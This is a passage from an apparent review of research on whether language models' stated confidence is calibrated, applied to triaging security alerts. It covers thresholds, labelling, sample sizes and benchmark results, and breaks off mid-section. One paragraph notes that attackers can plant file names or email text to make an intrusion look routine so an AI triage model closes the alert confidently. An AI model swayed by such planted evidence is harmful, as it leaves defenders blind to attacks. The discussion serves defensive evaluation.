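Small calibration errors matter a lot here. If a model states 0.995 confidence that alerts are benign and is right 97.5% of the time, the gap is only 0.02, but the probability of an attack is 2.5%, five times the 0.5% threshold.

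The threshold also has to hold for each alert, not only on average. A SOC could meet the CrowdStrike analysts' standard that 98% of closed alerts be benign by closing 900 alerts that each have a 0.1% chance of being an attack and 100 that each have a 19% chance. It would do better to review the 100, which contain nearly all the expected attacks.

### A simulation with unequal costs

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated the effect of calibrated confidence when a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. They used UNSW-NB15, a public data set of network connections, and treated each connection as an alert. Two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, computed the probability that each alert was an attack. These probabilities apply only to the verdict, since the classifiers gave no reasons,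 and no language model was involved.

The simulation compared three rules for escalating alerts. The baseline escalated alerts with a raw probability of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" rule required at least 0.7, to represent analysts who act only on high confidence. The "aligned" rule used calibrated probabilities and the cost-based threshold of 0.09.

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
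|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the total cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the baseline. But it changed both the calibration and the threshold, and Chowdhury and Tanvir did not test raw probabilities at 0.09, so the results do not show how much calibration contributed. When they used calibrated probabilities at every threshold, the cost rose steeply as the threshold rose, so the lower threshold probably accounts for much of the gain. They also did not compare the rule with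 escalating every alert, which would miss no attacks and cost one unit per harmless alert.

The aligned rule also included a safety measure that escalated alerts with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even if they fell below the threshold. The measure had no effect because the threshold was 0.09, below that entire range.

Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute the differences to how an interface presents confidence, but no analyst saw any of the interfaces. They describe a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, partly in the past tense, but leave it to future work because they had limited resources and needed ethics approval. The simulation supports matching the threshold to the costs, but it provides no evidence about how people respond to calibrated figures.

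### Labels for the truth and relevance of each reason

The reasons need their own labels, because a correct verdict can come with an invalid explanation. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases each. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, but gave a valid explanation for only 22. Some of the rejected explanations were true. One analyst wrote that the security software had recognised a tool as malicious, which was correct but would fit any alert from that software.

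Each reason needs one label for whether it is true and another for whether it is relevant to the verdict. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, applied both kinds of label to 1,913 claims in language models' answers to general questions. Three annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence, with a separate label for claims that nobody could check, such as opinions. They also marked whether each claim answered the question directly, added related information or was irrelevant. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly.

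Without the relevance label, a model could improve its measured calibration by adding trivial statements. Suppose it gives 100 substantial reasons at 0.9 confidence, and 70 are right. If it adds 200 trivial statements at 0.9, such as the time of the alert, and all are true, then 270 of 300 reasons are right. Overall accuracy now matches the stated confidence, although still only 70 of the 100 substantial reasons are right.

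The result also depends on how undecidable claims are counted. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 929 claims were supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecidable. Suppose a model had stated 0.8 confidence for every claim. If the undecidable claims were left out, it would look well calibrated, since 79% of the rest were supported. If they were counted as wrong, only 53% of its claims would be right. Anyone testing reasons in alerts has to decide in advance how to count such cases, because gaps in the logs will make some statements impossible to check.

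The test also needs a rule for what counts as one reason. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that people and language models disagree substantially on how many separate facts a text contains. "An unknown device logged in from a new country" could count as one reason or two. If its two halves are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of being true, the whole sentence has a 0.81 probability of being true.

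### How far labellers agree

Security experts agree more readily on verdicts than on what an investigation should find. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services had five security engineers label 794 simulated incidents. The engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). Their lists of findings that required investigation beyond the alert overlapped by 81.3% on average (shared findings divided by all findings on either list).

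Even the agreement on verdicts is too low to test a threshold of 0.005. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 5.8% of cases implies an average error rate of at least 2.9% before discussion. The engineers discussed and resolved their disagreements, which should reduce errors but cannot correct cases where both made the same mistake.

To test per-reason confidence, the tester has to label every reason the model gave as true or false. A list of expected findings is also not enough. The tester can use it to check which important facts the model found, but a reason missing from the list may still be true.

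Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 claims. All three sets of labels matched on whether the claim was true for 94% of the claims, and on how important it was for 96%. The new annotators received the passage that the original annotators had used, so the test did not cover the harder job of finding the evidence.

Using a language model as the labeller is cheaper but less reliable, especially for negative labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared automatic labels with those of two people on general claims. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of one method's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, and 99% of "relevant" labels but only 55% of "irrelevant" ones. A test using such labels could count many sound reasons as errors and make the model being tested look more overconfident than it is.

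### How many cases a test needs

If the true accuracy is *q*, the accuracy measured on *n* independent cases has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). For a calibrated model, the standard error on 100 cases with stated confidence near 0.9 is 0.03, so measured accuracy would usually fall between 84% and 96%. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a true accuracy of 0.7, but not to distinguish 0.9 from 0.87. Halving the standard error takes 400 cases.

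The test needs that many reasons at each confidence level. Reasons from the same record are not independent, because if the model has misidentified the account, every reason about it may be wrong. With three reasons per record and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 100 reasons give only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.04.

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to label each claim, or about $85 for an average answer with 11 claims. At the same rate, labelling 100 reasons at each of five confidence levels would cost $3,750, though labels from security analysts could well cost more.

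Testing a threshold for closing alerts takes even more cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of closed alerts are attacks, a SOC would have to review a random sample of about 600 closed alerts and find no attacks.

### Missing labels and analysts' verdicts

Closed alerts often have no reliable label because nobody investigated them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses this "selective labels" problem in predicting patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose outcome doctors can observe. Results based only on the observed cases can be biased.

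Checking only the most suspicious alerts can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 benign verdicts at 0.95 confidence, and analysts check the 100 that look most suspicious. They find ten attacks, so the model appears to be right 90% of the time. If the other 900 alerts are harmless, the true figure is 99%. A SOC makes the opposite error when it counts every closed alert without a later incident as benign, because unnoticed attacks then count as correct verdicts.

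Later incident reports can correct some labels, but slowly. Yang and colleagues found that investigations after an attack at the Illinois centre took 53 days on average. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is faster and avoids the bias. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage system with sampled checks of automatically closed alerts, in which a single missed threat triggers a revision of the model's instructions. Neither method covers attacks that set off no alert, and network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined.

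Many tests use analysts' past verdicts as the correct answers. Chen, Long and Wang did so with data from a large company's SOC, and they describe the labels as a reflection of that company's systems and tolerance for risk, not a universal truth. Agreement with such labels shows that the model follows local practice, which is useful, but a confidence of 0.9 then means a 90% chance that an analyst would give the same verdict, rather than that the verdict is correct. The right label can also change. Once the firewall blocks a malicious address, an alert about it that previously required escalation may be safe to close. A threshold that works on one period's alerts may therefore fail on later ones.

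Analysts' verdicts are even less suitable as correct answers if the analysts have seen the model's answer. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that analysts in a university SOC reused an AI assistant's output in more than 90% of the closing reports for tickets on which they had consulted it. A tester who treated those reports as correct answers would partly be comparing the model with itself. For a fair test, the person who labels the case should not see the model's verdict, reasons or confidence.

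Replaying known attacks avoids this problem. Tsegai and colleagues fed recorded logs into a monitoring system and matched the resulting alerts to the documented attack steps, so the labels did not depend on anyone's verdict. Someone still has to label the reasons, and the share of attacks may be unrealistic. In *SIR-Bench*, 60% of cases are attacks. If a model's 0.9 confidence in "malicious" is calibrated on such a mix, the evidence behind it has a likelihood ratio of 6. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.06.

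## Tests of stated confidence on questions and classification tasks

Labelled alerts are scarce, so most tests of stated confidence use exam questions, quizzes and other tasks with known answers. The model usually gives one figure for its whole answer, which is comparable to confidence in an alert's verdict rather than in each reason for it. In most of these tests, the figures are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but too high on average, especially on hard questions.

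*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces the idea of having models state their confidence to 2022. That year, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to state probabilities that correlate well with its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was true and used the probability of the word "true" as the confidence, a method known as P(True). In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence was still often too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express certainty.

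### Accuracy and calibration can diverge

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote the questions himself, and the team keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are multi-step calculations, and a quarter ask for a single word from a well-known book. The rest ask for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt requested a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

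In the table, the last column is the Brier score that each would have had by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
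| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, so its larger number of right answers should have given it the better score. Compared with a constant confidence figure, Claude's varying figures improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040. Gemini 2.5 Pro's varying figures did not improve its score, and an analyst would have been better off ignoring Flash-Lite's.

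ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, a random guesser who states 25% every time and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The comparison is a little harsh, because someone who knows that they are guessing gets a good Brier score by being wrong and expecting it. Claude Opus 4.1 missed this baseline with 0.191, yet clearly beat the 0.220 it would have scored with a constant figure.

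Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always beat older ones, as Flash-Lite was among the most recent tested but scored worse than some older models. The human result comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

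Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions after publishing their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This average combines cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. Both occurred among three of the models on logic puzzles from a law school admission test (LSAT) and reading questions from a college admission test (SAT).

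| Model | Logic: confidence | Logic: accuracy | Reading: confidence | Reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |

GPT-4o stated higher confidence on the logic puzzles, most of which it got wrong, than on the reading questions, most of which it got right. The puzzles were easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its stated confidence on them roughly matched its accuracy. The logic results come from only 86 puzzles because Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer.

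Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Part of the explanation is statistical. A model that gave 80% confidence for every answer would be 20 points overconfident on questions it got right 60% of the time, and 15 points underconfident on questions it got right 95% of the time. Real models' confidence figures vary with difficulty, but less than their accuracy does, so they show smaller errors of the same kind.

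To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the team asked models to predict the age at which an American of a given sex and current age would die, and to estimate the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the correct probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

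Some models may have memorized the tables. An automatic check found clear signs of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained in the answers without these signs.

If the effect carries over to triage, confidence will be too high on ambiguous alerts, where an analyst most needs a warning, and too low on routine ones. Subtracting nine points from every figure would correct the average but make the figures on routine alerts even more underconfident. A correction fitted to one mix of easy and hard alerts could also fail when the mix changes, for example after the SOC switches off a noisy rule.

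### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and may try alternatives and revise earlier steps along the way. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models from four model families with non-reasoning models from the same families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six data sets and, for each answer, chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures used (ECE, Brier score and AUROC).

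The count may be slightly off because the paper's results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six data sets, so one set is probably a copying error. The other reasoning models show the same advantage, and higher accuracy does not explain it. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

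Yoon and colleagues tested in three ways whether the reasoning itself caused the improvement:

- They stopped the models at ten points along the way and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models went on, but not in the others.
- They deleted parts of one model's reasoning and had it answer again. On trivia questions, its ECE was 0.04 with the full text, 0.06 without the passage about its own confidence, and 0.16 without the alternatives and changes of mind.
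- They showed non-reasoning models three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.15 to 0.03.

Considering alternatives therefore mattered more than reflecting on confidence. Extra length alone did not reliably improve calibration when the researchers made models continue by adding the word "Wait".

Reasoning models rarely express serious doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three such models, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. The stated confidence clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers.

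Rewarding one of these models for accurate confidence during training lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on the confidence figures it writes, and this model rarely wrote a low one. Fine-tuning the model first on examples with confidence spread across the whole range improved both calibration and discrimination. Canale's triage models, by contrast, were trained on examples that all carried a confidence of 0.9.

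### A favourable result from automated grading

Grading a student's answer resembles triage in that the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on a piece of evidence. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues had seven open models judge whether answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met a marking criterion. They compared the models' stated confidence with confidence computed in two ways, from the probability of the verdict word and from the agreement among five runs.

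| Method | Average ECE, small models | Average ECE, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.142 |
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.226 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.240 | 0.221 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on all three data sets, for both small and large models. Confidence based on agreement between repeated runs was poorly calibrated, even though it took five times as many runs, because the models usually gave the same verdict each time. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, which counts as a confidence of 1.0, and even the smallest possible majority, three of five, counts as 0.6. The average confidence was therefore about 0.97, although only about 74% of the verdicts were right.

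Stated confidence did much less well at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The large models' AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64, and the probability of the verdict word did slightly better on two of the three data sets. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had Brier scores of 0.182, 0.162 and 0.196 on the three data sets. It would have scored almost the same (0.187, 0.165 and 0.191) if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

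This limits how much work the figures can save. If a school accepted errors in 10% of automatic grades, GPT-OSS-120B could grade about 20% of the general science answers by itself. At a 5% error rate, the share would fall to 11.5%. The CrowdStrike analysts' standard for closing detections allows an error rate of only 2%.

Reasoning had mixed effects on calibration in these tests. The thinking version of Qwen3-80B had a lower ECE than the standard version on long chemistry answers (0.14 against 0.20), but a higher one on short answers in general science (0.16 against 0.13) and electronics (0.20 against 0.13). For GPT-OSS-120B, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

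### Self-scores on astronomical alerts

Astronomers also have to triage alerts. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky, sends one whenever something appears to have changed, and many turn out to be imaging artefacts. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 1,500 of these alerts. The models had to reject the artefacts and classify the rest as asteroids, supernovae, variable stars or active galactic nuclei. Each record contained the key evidence, the leading interpretation and the alternatives, and the model scored each part from 0 to 5.

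This test is closer to per-reason confidence than the others, but the scores are ratings of the quality of a piece of reasoning, not probabilities. The main analysis also averaged the three scores and checked them only against the final classification.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with self-score of 4 or more | Accuracy with self-score below 4 | Alerts with self-score below 4 | Correlation with being right |
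|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no thinking | 48.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% | 494 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, no thinking | 43.7% | 44.1% | 27.8% | 36 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4, high thinking | 51.1% | 51.9% | 41.5% | 118 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 60.6% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 498 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking | 44.3% | | | 2 at most | 0.005 |

With thinking off, Claude's self-scores were useful, because its verdicts were 14 points less likely to be right on alerts it scored lower. Thinking made Claude much more accurate, but its scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This conflicts with the findings of Yoon and colleagues, although their models were much smaller and rated the probability of an answer instead of the quality of their reasoning. A SOC that turns on thinking to get better verdicts should therefore test the confidence figures again.

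GPT-5.4's confidence scores also tended to be higher when its answers were correct, but it gave so few low scores that they would rarely help an analyst. Most other models gave nearly every answer a score of at least 4 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 4.89, and got 42% of answers right. Across the 13 configurations, the more accurate ones tended to have lower confidence scores, so a buyer who compared products by confidence could easily choose a less accurate one.

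Chen and colleagues then asked five configurations to re-examine 35 alerts with low self-scores. With thinking turned off, Claude improved from 37% to 80% correct without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed no classifications but raised its average self-score by 0.43. The configurations did not re-examine alerts with high self-scores, so it remains unclear whether the low scores had identified the mistakes that Claude could fix.

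### Why stated confidence is too high

One proposed cause is that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models the same questions and answers, presenting each answer both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions.

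In the main test, the researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, so the answers were not really the model's own and included wrong ones it might never have chosen. One prompt also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Still, sending the finished answer back in a new request, as if a user had written it, and asking for the confidence then reduced overconfidence without retraining. This is easy to try, and a SOC could do the same with a verdict or a single reason.

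Training is probably a larger cause. The same study compared raw models, which only predict text, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning raised the ECE of the models' answer probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer a confident tone, which would teach models to use one.

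Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence figures. Two small models, each with three billion parameters, answered factual questions and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones, left everything else unchanged and asked for the confidence again. They focused on cases where the correct answer made the model much less confident. Both answers appeared in the model's own turn, so a tendency to give higher confidence to answers in its own turn cannot explain the drop.

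The researchers compared the models' internal activity in the two versions and identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high figures over low ones. The researchers also adjusted only ten components while the models rated all their answers to one set of questions. ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. The components clearly influence the stated figure, but the improvement does not show that the models became better at recognising their mistakes, because lowering every figure would also reduce ECE on questions that small models often get wrong.

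Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found signs that a model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. They had models with seven to eight billion parameters answer each question 50 times and measured how often the answers were right. A linear formula could then estimate that accuracy from a model's internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates correlated at 0.80 with the measured accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

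A second formula predicted the confidence that the model would state. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and the similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). To check that the second direction controls the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar pushed the models' activity along it. On mathematics questions, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on which way they pushed. Reading the activity along the first direction and adjusting the activity along the second to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

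Whether the model answered and rated its confidence in the same response also mattered. In a related comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's internal directions for accuracy and confidence had a similarity of up to 0.26 when it only rated its chance of answering correctly, but as low as −0.63 when it did both in one response. This is worrying because triage systems usually ask for the verdict and the confidence together. But the result concerns internal directions in a small, older model, and in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models that did both in one response were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

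### Prompt wording and scales

The same model can state very different confidence figures for the same question, depending on the prompt. Miao and Ungar tested 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence. For some questions, the model stated a figure above 0.75 under one instruction and below 0.25 under another. A SOC that edits its triage prompt may therefore change what its confidence thresholds mean, even if the verdicts stay the same.

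The scale used to state confidence also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared percentages, seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and P(True). For answers in the model's own turn, the phrases had a lower ECE than the percentages in five of the six models, and P(True) had the lowest ECE of the three in five of the six. The ECE for the phrases depends partly on how the researchers converted them into numbers. They spaced the phrases evenly, so "high" became 0.83.

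P(True) and the probability of the verdict word are both forms of computed confidence, but they measure different things. The success of P(True) therefore does not necessarily contradict the grading study, where stated figures beat the probability of the verdict word. P(True) comes from a follow-up question about a finished answer, whereas written reasoning can settle the verdict word before the model writes it, as in Khanna and colleagues' triage model. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4o and two Llama models, whose answer probabilities after written reasoning tended to be higher than their stated figures and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

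Models may still give coarse figures when the scale allows finer ones. In the life-expectancy test, which allowed any figure between 0 and 1, 91% of the figures from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. The reasoning models' figures also followed the true probability much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48.

Scales that look alike may not be interchangeable. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 1 to 10 and converted it so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. A 5 therefore became 0.44, while another system might convert it to 0.5.

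Asking about each possibility separately can produce figures that contradict one another. Only one option in a multiple-choice question is right, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about four options one at a time, the average totals were between 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on whose answer each option appeared to be. A triage prompt could avoid this by making the model divide 100% among a successful attack, a failed attempt and a benign trigger. The figures could still be overconfident, as GPT-4o's 86% on the logic puzzles was with this type of prompt.

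### How far the results apply to security alerts

The tests give good reason not to read a stated 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right until someone has checked that model with that prompt. They are much less useful for estimating how large the error would be in a SOC. Even the lowest ECE of any model on Confidence Bench, 0.067, is much larger than a threshold for closing alerts such as 0.005, but the error near that threshold could be smaller or larger than the ECE.

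Attacks are also much rarer among security alerts than right answers are in these tests. Chen and colleagues chose 300 astronomical alerts of each type because the mix of types in the real stream is so uneven. The balanced sample tests reasoning more fairly, but it removes the need to estimate base rates, on which triage depends.

Some of the questions did lack information. On the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench, the best models rated their answers as guesses, with about 25% confidence, which was slightly too low. But those questions were obviously missing information, and the prompt supplied the right figure for a guess. Nothing in the business-trip alert shows that a fact is missing. The life-expectancy questions are more like the alert, because the model has to turn a few facts about a person into a probability. But life tables are public, while no public table lists how often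 an unknown device means an attack at a particular company.

An attacker can also choose some of what the model reads, such as file names and the text of emails, and can make an intrusion look like routine maintenance. The model may then be most confident where it is wrong. The nearest equivalent is a question set used by Michael and colleagues, in which about half of the answers were plausible inventions and the prompt presented each answer as the model's own. About 52% of the answers were correct. Average stated confidence was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, 76% for GPT-4o and 54% for o3. The inventions were fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing the evidence until the alert is closed.

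## Tests of confidence attached to single claims and reasoning steps

Some studies attach a confidence figure to each claim or reasoning step in a response. These studies provide the closest evidence on confidence figures for individual reasons. Without special training, models often give almost everything they write the same high figure. Training mainly improves how well the figures separate true claims from false ones.

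### Asking models to rate their own explanations

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to measure models' confidence in their explanations. InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered maths and common-sense questions step by step and gave a confidence for each step and for the final answer. In a second version, the models scored how important each word of the question was and gave a confidence in those scores. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% across both versions and was almost always 100%.

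One printed example shows that a stated confidence of 100% can tell the reader little. Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The response assigns 60% of the importance to "peaches", 20% to each name, and none to the numbers 17 and 11. It then gives the correct answer, 28, with 100% confidence. The prompt defines confidence as certainty about the importance scores but places it beside the final answer, so the 100% could refer to either.

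Tanneru and colleagues also estimated a model's confidence from how similar its explanations were when they reworded a question ten times or ran the same question five times. Explanations of right answers were more consistent on average than those of wrong answers, but the evidence for this is weak. With 100 questions per data set, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and in none of ten for GPT-3.5.

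These models are old, but most configurations in the 2026 test on astronomical alerts also gave nearly all their reasoning a high score.

### How a response becomes a list of scored claims

A long response can mix true and false statements, so researchers first split it into atomic claims. Each atomic claim states one fact that a reader can check without seeing the rest of the response. The usual procedure has five steps:

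1. The model writes its response.
2. The same model or another one splits the response into claims and replaces pronouns with names. "It logged in from a new country and downloaded 400 files" becomes one claim about the account's login and another about its downloads.
3. Each claim receives a confidence. The model may state it, or the tester may compute it from the probabilities of the claim's words or from the share of repeated responses that contain the same claim.
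4. A checker, usually another language model, compares each claim with evidence such as a Wikipedia page or search results, and marks it as supported or not.
5. The tester compares the confidence figures with the marks.

Mistakes in steps 2 and 4 affect the result. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports a manual check of 50 examples that found extraction errors in up to about 12% of claims. Typical errors were claims that still contained two facts or that made no sense without the full response.

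### Calibrating claims without retraining the model

Abbasli and colleagues wanted a method for models that users can reach only through an API and cannot retrain. GPT-4o-mini split each response into claims of at most 15 words, usually three to five on trivia questions. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the verification score was a confidence stated in words, which the researchers converted into a number. For three smaller open models, it was the average probability of the claim's words. The researchers then combined this score with the share of repeated responses that contained the claim, choosing the mix separately for each model, and rescaled the result on training data.

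The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The whole-answer figures come from the probabilities of the answer's words.

| Model | Whole answer | Whole answer, rescaled | Single claims | Weight of repeated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 1.0 |

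The claim-level method had a lower ECE than the unscaled whole-answer figure for only two of the four models, and a lower ECE than the rescaled one only for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result is not evidence about stated confidence, because a weight of 1.0 means the figure came entirely from repeated responses. Its claim-level figures also had a worse Brier score than the whole-answer figure (0.208 against 0.163) and a worse AUROC (0.62 against 0.77), so the low ECE did not make them more useful for choosing which claims to check.

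DeepSeek-R1's claim-level figures on TriviaQA relied on stated confidence alone, and asking about each claim made little difference. The claim-level figures had an ECE of 0.087 and an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.067 and 0.59 for a single stated figure on the whole answer.

The method did worst on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4o's stated figures for single claims had an ECE of 0.412 and an AUROC of 0.37, so false claims tended to receive higher confidence than true ones. Cross-examination, in which one model questions another to find contradictions, had a much lower ECE of 0.112. Comparing repeated responses does little to catch a misconception, since the model may repeat it every time. Similarly, when an intrusion is disguised as routine maintenance, checking an outside source such as the maintenance schedule would be more useful than getting another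 confidence figure.

### Training a model to write a figure for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before writing the final answer. Their method, CURE, has three stages:

- **Format.** The model learns from examples in which an automatic fact-checker has guided the confidence figures, with more than 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards claims that are relevant and possible to check.
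- **Confidence.** The model sees pairs of responses with the same claims but different figures, and learns to prefer the one whose figures fit the facts.
- **Accuracy.** Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This stage leaves the words and numbers that express confidence out of the reward.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and three sets of questions that require long factual answers. The baselines included the original model and LitCab, which adjusts a model's word probabilities to improve calibration. On FactBench, a set of questions based on real user requests, ECE was 0.162 for the original model, 0.212 for LitCab and 0.136 for CURE after all three stages. AUROC was 0.54, 0.58 and 0.67, respectively.

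The next table adds the Brier score that a constant figure equal to the overall accuracy would have earned.

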